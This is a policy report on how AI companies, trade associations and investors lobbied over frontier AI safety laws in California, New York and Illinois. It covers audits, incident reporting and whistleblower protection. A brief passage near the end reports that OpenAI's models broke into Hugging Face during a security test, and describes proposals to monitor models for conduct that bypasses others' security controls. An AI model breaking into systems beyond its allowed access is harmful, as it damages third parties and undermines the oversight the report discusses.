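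Meta had more to lose than its rivals from duties that continued after release, because it let anyone download its Llama models. It argued that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for everything other people did with them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out that the bill wouldn't have applied to the Llama models Meta released that July. But the largest had taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so a successor trained with about three times as much compute could have crossed the bill's threshold. The compute used to train leading models was then growing about fourfold a year.

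The August amendments did little about cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which is the harder problem for developers of open models. After the bill passed, Meta called it "well intended but not ready to become law", according to CalMatters (2024).

Smaller organisations in the open-source community were less critical of the bill. Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face wrote to Wiener that they shared the bill's goals, and asked him to improve it so that it would not harm open-source developers.

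Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes this warning and mentions a long letter from Microsoft, but gives none of the letter's arguments. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* names Microsoft among the companies that lobbied against the bill.

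The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblower protection in their letters. Anthropic, the developer friendliest to the bill, openly objected to whistleblower protection, fearing that broad protection would let employees leak intellectual property over matters that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Voluntary commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul committed to publish safety frameworks. This commitment overlapped with the bill, as the White House commitments of 2023 did. Senator Scott Wiener's office later listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that had voluntarily committed to test their models and establish safety protocols.

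| Developer | Voluntary practice or promise | What it did not want in California law | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, including tests of each generation of models | State standards for the protocol, enforceable before harm | The science is too young, and rules could lock in poor practices |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; White House commitments on safety and evaluation | Safety protocols overseen by the state | National security and competitiveness need federal rules |
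| Google | Frontier Safety Framework; commitment to safety testing | The bill's package of testing and safety duties | California would become a poor place to develop AI |
| Meta | Commitments to safety testing and protocols | Compulsory testing and duties for open models | No agreed benchmarks; less open-source release |

Of the four, only Anthropic asked for part of its own practice to become law. It wanted every large developer to be required to publish a protocol and be honest about it.

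Meta's reason is the hardest to reconcile with its promises, since a company that can promise to test its models can presumably test them. But a company decides for itself whether it has kept a voluntary promise, whereas under SB 1047 a court might have decided without an agreed benchmark. That is a reasonable objection to a vague legal standard, but a weak objection to a requirement to publish a protocol and follow it.

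### Investors and supporters in business

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed case against the bill, and some of its objections were sound. It pointed out that the bill's threshold for fine-tuning had no minimum cost, and the August amendments later added one of $10 million. It also predicted that executives required to describe a model's risks under penalty of perjury would protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, making the documents less informative.

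The firm wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The main duties applied only to people who crossed the fine-tuning threshold.

The firm's evidence that the bill would soon reach many start-ups was also faulty. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection knew of no such model. The firm's point that some start-ups raise well over $100 million to train models was stronger, though a company that spends that much on one model can probably afford to test it.

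Andreessen Horowitz compared the required shutdown capability to an encryption back door that hackers could exploit. But a developer could comply by being able to stop the copies of the model on its own servers, without building a switch into the model. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, but no court ruled on that claim because the bill never became law.

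Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders warned in a joint letter that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". They also claimed, based on the perjury clause, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

Elon Musk was the bill's best-known supporter in business. On 26 August he called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it, since he had long wanted AI regulated like any other potentially dangerous product. His company xAI was developing large models, so the bill's duties could apply to it. Ari Kagan, a co-founder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, told CalMatters that dropping the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but he still supported it.

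### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He mainly criticized it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is the industry's argument for regulating uses, which companies had also made in Brussels. His criticism overstates the burden, because the bill required developers to guard against critical harm and set no separate rules for each ordinary function.

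Newsom also complained that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. The associations had made the same point about small models. Andreessen Horowitz worried instead that the bill would cover too many companies, while Anthropic approved of its focus on large developers. Newsom's complaint is a poor reason to leave the largest models, like the smaller ones, without binding rules.

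Newsom wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. His position resembles Meta and Anthropic's argument that the science of testing was immature. But he did not accept the stronger claim by NetChoice (2024) and others that the harms were "entirely theoretical". He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

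He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He wanted safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for "bad actors", and the bill's supporters could fairly say it already provided both.

Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement published by his office that Governor Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the bill. Newsom's message mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but not open models, start-ups or developers' liability for misuse, which were prominent in many of the letters against the bill.

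## Why did California's SB 53 meet less resistance?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to advise California on regulating frontier models. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The other two were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Senator Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

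Trade associations also opposed SB 53, but they were more willing to negotiate. In 2024, CalChamber's coalition had told legislators that no clarification could fix SB 1047. In July 2025, it registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 53 and wrote that it expected amendments to address its concerns. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, and legislators trimmed it again in September, shortly before passing it.

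### What the working group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the experts' conclusions without endorsing any bill. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify". The report argued that because developers know more about their models than anyone else, the state should require them to share what they know and ensure that outsiders can check it.

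The case for disclosure rested partly on how little companies were revealing. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. The group also drew on the history of energy companies, which did not fully share what they knew about climate change with policymakers.

Bommasani and colleagues considered disclosure insufficient by itself because a company can disclose only what it knows. They called independent risk assessment "essential" and wanted legal protection for outside researchers, since companies' terms of service often prohibit safety testing. They suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to dangers that don't involve breaking the law. They wrote that covering contractors as well would improve accountability but might require companies to set up extra reporting channels.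 For incident reporting, they recommended starting with a narrow list of harms and expanding it with experience.

Transformer noted that the group avoided any serious discussion of legal liability. That was convenient for Wiener, because liability for other people's misuse had been one of the hardest disputes over SB 1047.

### A company's own rules become binding

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer releases a model without those tests, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. A competitor that promised only internal tests could legally skip the outside ones, and no state official decides whether either company's framework is good enough.

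This design removed the objection Anthropic and Meta both raised in 2024, that the state would enforce safety standards before anyone knew what they should be. Its weakness is that a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise as little as possible. Publication limits this somewhat, since customers and critics can compare companies' frameworks. Transformer adds that a published policy could help a jury decide what counts as reasonable care if someone sues a developer.

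Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers who take their concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. A company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

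The bill's sponsors and their allies called these requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter published by the AI advocacy group Encode (2025). That was roughly true for the leading developers, which helps explain why none of them fought the bill as openly as they had fought SB 1047.

### The dispute over audits

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a requirement to SB 53 for annual independent audits starting in 2030. An auditor would report whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to judge. Committee staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They chose 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

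The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Newsom on 12 August to veto SB 53. It wanted federal rules instead, and its main complaint about the bill itself was the audits, which it said would create "an unworkable compliance regime". Nine days later, the Business Software Alliance (2025) argued in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that auditors had no agreed standards to apply, that companies had no good way to choose an auditor, and that audits could expose trade secrets and personal data. It preferred internal impact assessments.

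BSA was right that the auditing profession was immature, and people who commented on the working group's draft had said the same. But the bill asked auditors to check whether a company did what it said it would do, not to certify that a model was safe. That task is easier and needs fewer technical standards. BSA also claimed that the bill didn't protect trade secrets in the summaries auditors would send to the attorney general. The July amendments exempted those summaries from the state's public records law and barred the attorney general from revealing trade secrets in public reports. Internal assessments can't replace an audit, because the company would still be checking itself.

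Legislators removed the audits from the bill on 5 September. This took most of the verification out of its "trust but verify" approach and left the state to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and whatever companies published. Illinois included audits in its own legislation the following year.

### Who had asked for the other changes?

On 11 September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a list of changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". The committee didn't identify who had raised each concern. Some changes closely match a request in the opponents' letters, while others go further than anyone had asked in writing.

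In July, the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million for large developers, a figure taken from a proposal by Anthropic, to spare smaller start-ups. The threshold later rose to $500 million. Chamber of Progress had complained that the bill's paperwork would burden start-ups, and OpenAI asked Newsom in August to exempt smaller developers, but neither proposed $500 million. CalChamber's coalition objected to any threshold based on a developer's size.

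The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. This sounds like a large concession, but the July version had several levels:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, with 30 days to correct a first one
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation that endangered nobody, or an unknowing one that created a serious danger
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created a serious danger, and up to $10 million for a later one

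The September version set a single maximum penalty of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. This lowered the maximum only for companies that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For an honest paperwork error, the maximum rose a hundredfold, and the 30-day grace period disappeared. CalChamber's coalition had reason to complain, since it had asked for proportionate penalties and 60 days to correct violations. Neither the letters quoted by committee staff nor those from BSA and CTA proposed a $1 million cap.

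SB 53's whistleblower protections for contractors were dropped before the bill passed. In July, CalChamber's coalition had objected to defining contractors as "employees", because this might confuse their legal status elsewhere, but it suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. Legislators instead left contractors out, so an outside specialist hired to attack a company's model in tests has no protection under SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

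By September the coalition was arguing that existing law already protected whistleblowers. That is partly true, since California bars employers from punishing employees who report violations of the law, and breaking a published framework is now such a violation. However, an employee may discover a serious danger that neither the law nor the company's framework covers. SB 53 protects employees who report such a danger if their job is to manage those risks.

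The July version of SB 53 would have made developers publish assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, whereas the final law has them send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. CalChamber's coalition had warned in July that detailed disclosures would help attackers, comparing them to a bank publishing the location of its security cameras, but the excerpts don't mention internal use specifically. Even after the change, the coalition called reporting every three months unnecessary and questioned whether the state could keep the summaries safe. The security concern is reasonable, but the objection to the schedule is weak because a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

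Many of the smaller changes closely follow the coalition's July letter.

| What CalChamber's coalition asked for in July | What the September text did |
|---|---|
| Simplify three overlapping definitions of risk | Merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" |
| Exclude publicly available information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Excluded both |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Exempted reasonable statements made in good faith |
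| Let developers use existing model cards | Allowed this |
| Require less detail about safety practices | Simplified the requirements |
| Stop the attorney general from redefining who is covered | Left changes to the legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents | Kept 15 days, but let developers amend their reports |
| Limit responsibility for models that others modify | Did not satisfy the coalition, which repeated the request |

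Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The amendments match the coalition's requests, which supports that account, at least for the drafting changes. It is unclear where the $500 million and $1 million figures came from. Transformer heard that companies made most of their complaints in Wiener's office, so whoever proposed the figures may never have put them in a public letter.

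### Which incidents count?

BSA also objected to the incident reporting rules, which in the version it read covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights. BSA pointed out that a company would have to file a report even if an employee gained access through a clerical error and changed nothing. It expected so many trivial reports that they would do little for safety.

That was a good criticism of the wording, but the amendment went much further than necessary. Legislators could have excluded harmless mistakes by staff, but they limited the category to incidents that result in death or bodily injury, so even a serious theft may not count. They also removed property damage from the category for loss of control over a model. A developer no longer had to tell the state when a model first reached a danger threshold in its own framework.

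BSA called the 15-day deadline unreasonable because the bill didn't say whether the 15 days began when a company suspected an incident or when it confirmed one. It also thought reporting would distract staff from dealing with the emergency. Yet BSA's members included OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, which all signed the EU Code of Practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days. The bill needed to clarify when the period began, but these companies evidently found a deadline of about that length acceptable in Europe.

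### Should small developers be covered?

In September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet told Wiener that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They warned that a small company could build a model capable of catastrophic harm, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A year earlier, CalChamber's coalition had told legislators that SB 1047 would harm start-ups.

The two positions are compatible in principle, because a law could cover every model with dangerous capabilities and exempt every harmless one, which would spare most start-ups. The coalition had already argued in 2024, before SB 53, that small models could be as dangerous as large ones. The working group agreed with the coalition, since Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size and also used DeepSeek as an example.

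But the coalition never explained how a legislator should identify the dangerous models. In 2024 it had attacked a performance-based test because nobody could tell which models it covered. In July 2025 it suggested that the law might anticipate future national or international benchmarks, which would leave the question open until someone agreed on them. Start-ups would also have to test their models to find out whether the law applied, adding to the compliance costs the coalition had wanted to spare them.

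The associations also exaggerated the gap in the bill when they wrote that it covered frontier models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers had to publish a basic report and disclose incidents too. SB 53's revenue threshold is unlikely to catch large companies that are merely experimenting with AI, which was the working group's other worry about size, because a company must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

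Commercial interest may explain part of the argument. Large developers paid for most of these associations' work on AI, or at least had much to lose from rules that applied only to them. In its July letter, CalChamber's coalition mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against granting competitive advantages. A rule covering all dangerous models, if one could be written, would protect the public better than one limited to rich companies. It would also spread the costs beyond the associations' largest members.

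### Anthropic's support

Anthropic was the only leading developer on the committee's list of supporters. The list also included a few smaller AI companies, such as Momentum, whose co-founder had backed SB 1047.

In its letter, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar safety policies. Its main argument was that as models became more powerful, developers could face growing pressure to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with rivals, and that a law would stop them from abandoning their commitments. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

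This is a stronger case for legislation than the claim that companies already behave well, because it explains why voluntary promises might fail. Still, SB 53 only partly solves the problem, because a developer under pressure can weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

Anthropic also said that SB 53 implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure. The working group had used the phrase to mean more than disclosure, and by the September hearing the bill no longer contained the audits that would have provided verification.

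### OpenAI's plan for equivalence

OpenAI didn't register a position with the committee. On 11 August, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had just announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security risks.

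Lehane argued that duplicate rules would waste effort and help Chinese competitors. He added that these frameworks allowed safety testing that a state could not do, including tests requiring sensitive information and national security expertise. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" of state rules arising from about 1,000 bills then before state legislatures.

OpenAI was right that California's rules overlap with Europe's. A company that follows the Code must already write a safety framework, assess its models and report incidents, often faster than California requires. Transformer called the alternatives looser than California's rules, which is unfair to much of the Code. But the Code gives the public much less information, since companies have to publish summaries only where necessary. California's emergency officials also would not receive the reports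 that companies send to Brussels.

The federal option was weaker. Lehane didn't say what a "safety-oriented agreement" had to contain, so a company might qualify by letting an agency test its models, without publishing a framework or protecting whistleblowers. Under his wording, signing was also enough to get the exemption. A better version would have required companies to show they met equivalent duties, and ended the exemption if they stopped.

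Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the company's interest in harmonisation "very disingenuous" because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected it simply wanted fewer bills.

Legislators adopted a much narrower form of equivalence. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict as SB 53 and address catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this might help lead to a national standard on incident reporting. The provision doesn't cover the EU Code or a private agreement between a company and an agency.

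### Meta and Google

Neither Meta nor Google appears as a supporter or opponent in the committee's July and September lists. Both had criticized SB 1047 under their own names. In 2025 they could leave the public argument to CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, though they may not have agreed with everything those groups wrote.

Meta was preparing for later fights over AI laws. Transformer reported that Meta launched a California political group in August to support candidates and oppose AI regulation. This suggests that Meta's silence on SB 53 was not approval, but it gives little indication of which parts of the bill Meta disliked.

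### Since the law took effect

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company denied it. Without an auditor's report, outsiders must rely largely on what the company has published to argue such cases.

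In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring better cybersecurity throughout development. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it also wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls.

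The proposal addresses a gap in SB 53's incident reporting. The deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that doesn't monitor its models may never discover one. A break-in that causes no injury may also fall outside the law's definition of an incident. The July 2025 version would have counted loss of control that damaged property, but legislators removed that wording while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents.

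Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who thought the rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused great expense and delay, so similar measures could be a serious expense for a smaller competitor. Kimura also accepted that increasingly capable models might need such protections. If the new duties applied only above the $500 million threshold, they would spare most newcomers but leave the same danger unmonitored at smaller companies.

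OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported doubts that the changes could pass in time, and noted that the company had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if the changes did not pass. Brundage repeated his earlier criticism in the Guardian: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

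On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, according to Nair (2026). They included SB 813, on independent assessments of AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. Both were awaiting Newsom's decision. A year earlier, BSA, whose members included OpenAI, had opposed the audits in SB 53 partly because auditors lacked such standards. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that the company also wanted Congress to set mandatory rules for advanced AI.

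## How did industry respond to New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53, and much of the industry asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law. In July 2026 Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, that also requires the annual audits California's legislators had removed from SB 53. Trade associations again opposed the audits, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

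### What New York legislators removed before the vote

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores wanted developers to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. An early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, included all four requirements and voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the act to the users of its products.

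On 12 May eight groups, including Chamber of Progress, CCIA, NetChoice, BSA and SIIA, asked legislative leaders to reconsider New York's RAISE Act. TechNet did not sign. In their letter, published by the R Street Institute as *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), the groups objected to the annual audits in particular, and argued that audits and other checks before release would slow development and hurt new companies most. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, a sum few new companies could afford.

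The groups also warned that developers might need "affirmative approval" to release a model, but the early version of the bill contained no such requirement and left the developer to judge the risk. They had a stronger objection to the exemption for Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, asking why any large models should be exempt if they are dangerous. However, that objection supports removing the exemption as much as it supports dropping the bill.

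CCIA (2025) wrote separately about liability on 3 June. It reused the engine comparison from the SB 1047 debate, arguing that an engine's maker isn't to blame if a mechanic modifies it and it explodes. It also defended liability waivers, which open-source licences usually contain because the publisher has no direct dealings with its users. That was a sound objection to the contract clause, which legislators removed before passing the bill.

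Amendments to New York's bill also narrowed developers' responsibility for harm caused by other people. The early version held developers responsible if they had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed, set three conditions. The developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's conduct, and the harm had to be reasonably preventable through better design or safeguards. Under this test, an engine maker would not be liable for a modification it couldn't have foreseen. But on 17 June CCIA told Hochul that the bill would eliminate the legal protections that developers use to manage this risk.

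Lawmakers also dropped the audit requirement and the whistleblower section before the vote. Bores explained that his office thought New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. MultiState gives no reason for dropping the audits. The timing suggests that the associations' objections may have contributed, but doesn't prove it. Some later accounts, including Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), say that the audit requirement survived until Hochul's rewrite, but the text that passed in June doesn't contain one.

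| Provision | Early version, spring 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual third-party audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, including contractors | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
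| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Same | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | Same | $1 million and $3 million |

### The campaign for a veto

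The main restriction left in the bill was a ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving either certain weapons or crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploying" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A developer that used a dangerous model to write its other software could therefore have broken the law without selling the model to anyone.

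Hedger (2025), in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, called terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" dangerously ambiguous. This was the industry's best argument, because the attorney general could seek $10 million before anyone was hurt and developers had no agreed standard for how much protection was enough. Anthropic and Meta had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

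Hedger also argued that requiring companies to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. He relied on a ruling NetChoice had won against California in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose decisions don't bind New York courts. If he is right, the same objection applies to SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, because both require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk.

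The AI Alliance (2025) predicted a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It expected providers to forbid New York companies from using their free models, leaving those companies to pay for alternatives or use outdated ones. Providers could try to do this through their licences, but they would give up a large market to avoid duties that most leading developers were already partly meeting.

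The Alliance also repeated the common objection that computing power is a bad proxy for risk. The bill partly allowed for this by covering models made by distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities) if the computing cost more than $5 million. But the Alliance also objected to duties on models derived from frontier models. The final law dropped distilled models, so it relies more heavily on computing power as a proxy for risk.

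Investors opposed New York's RAISE Act in the name of start-ups. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo saying that the act and other AI bills went "far beyond targeted oversight", according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The network later campaigned for a veto, predicting in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the law would hand much of the market to "entrenched tech companies". That prediction is hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold, which exempted most of those companies' smaller rivals.

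*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz in September, argued on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It argued that bills in California and New York risked imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweighed the local benefits. The RAISE Act applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which MultiState thinks could help it survive a Commerce Clause challenge. Most leading models are available there, though.

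Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, said in June 2025 that the RAISE Act and other bills would "squander" the state's lead in AI (Tech:NYC, 2025). Later that year, a group of technology companies and universities paid for advertisements against the act. Field (2025) put the cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and the potential audience at more than two million people.

The sponsors replied in August that the companies had just shown the RAISE Act to be workable. Gounardes (2025) pointed out in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed the EU Code of Practice. This was a good answer to complaints about safety plans and incident reports, but a less convincing one on the release ban, because signatories of the Code set their own criteria for unacceptable risk, while under the RAISE Act a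 court might have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

### What the governor changed

New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she signs a bill as passed and legislators promise to amend it the next year. This gave Hochul more influence over the text than Newsom had over SB 1047, since he had to sign the bill as written or veto it.

Governor Kathy Hochul's opening proposal replaced the text of the RAISE Act with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she proposed her changes after lobbying by the technology industry. In their letters in May and June, when SB 53 was still a bill, the industry associations had asked New York to reject the RAISE Act altogether. By December SB 53 was law,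 and Hochul could sign an act modeled on it without accepting the provisions the associations disliked most.

In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*), a complaint similar to NetChoice's. But the amendments removed the release ban instead of defining "unreasonable risk" more precisely. A developer can now release a model it considers dangerous if the release is consistent with its own framework and it publishes a summary of its assessment.

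The sponsors won some changes to Hochul's proposal. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, which starts once a developer reasonably believes one has occurred. They also strengthened the wording on safety frameworks, which must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks rather than how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must pay its costs and tell it who their main owners are. The office can also add reporting and publication requirements, a power that California's SB 53 doesn't give its regulator. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

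New York's final law keeps the June bill's 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer incidents. For example, the June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, even if nobody had yet been hurt, because the theft would show an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, published by the New York State Senate, the theft alone isn't a reportable incident. New York therefore gets reports sooner than California does, but on about the same narrow set of events.

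The new revenue threshold especially helps well-funded start-ups. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a company that had spent $200 million on training frontier models but had little revenue. The final law, like California's, gives such a company only the lighter duties of a smaller developer. Many venture-backed developers could be in this position. City & State New York notes that the June threshold would also have covered more Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue.

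The American Innovators Network thanked Governor Hochul for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech", but still warned small developers about a patchwork of state laws (*AIN Statement on RAISE Act*). Tech:NYC called alignment with California "a positive step". OpenAI was treating New York's law as part of a possible national model by April 2026, when it testified on the Illinois bill.

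### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, and a company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the duty applies. According to Morrison Foerster, the auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, where it deviated from them and how well its internal controls work. The auditor must also describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish the results, and must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

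*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes "we may also solicit external expert input" as typical of the vague commitments in several developers' existing frameworks. An auditor cannot check whether a developer has kept a commitment like this. If a framework instead promised that outside biologists would test every new model before release, an auditor could ask for the contracts, compare the test dates with the release dates and report any model released without this testing.

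A company can also pass by keeping every promise in a weak framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, said that company's model might still be "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wanted outside experts to judge the models' risks and readiness for release.

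### The associations' case against audits

TechNet told a legislative committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

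BSA had raised much the same objections in California. They are again only partly convincing, because the auditors check a company only against its own framework. Illinois also gave the new AI auditing profession about 18 months to prepare. Some of the auditors' judgements will still be subjective, especially on what counts as "substantial" compliance. Developers can reduce that problem by writing clearer commitments, but they may be tempted to make fewer commitments.

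The associations could have raised a different problem, which is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. This problem is familiar from financial auditing, and it calls for stronger rules on independence.

The objections persuaded few legislators. The House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

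### Why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them

Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI's support was more surprising. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* refers to a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, apparently OpenAI. In a statement to NBC News, an OpenAI spokesperson praised the legislature's "thoughtful framework for frontier AI safety", but the sentence quoted by the blog anintent does not mention audits. The companies' reasons for accepting the audit provisions therefore have to be inferred from their other statements and the bill's text.

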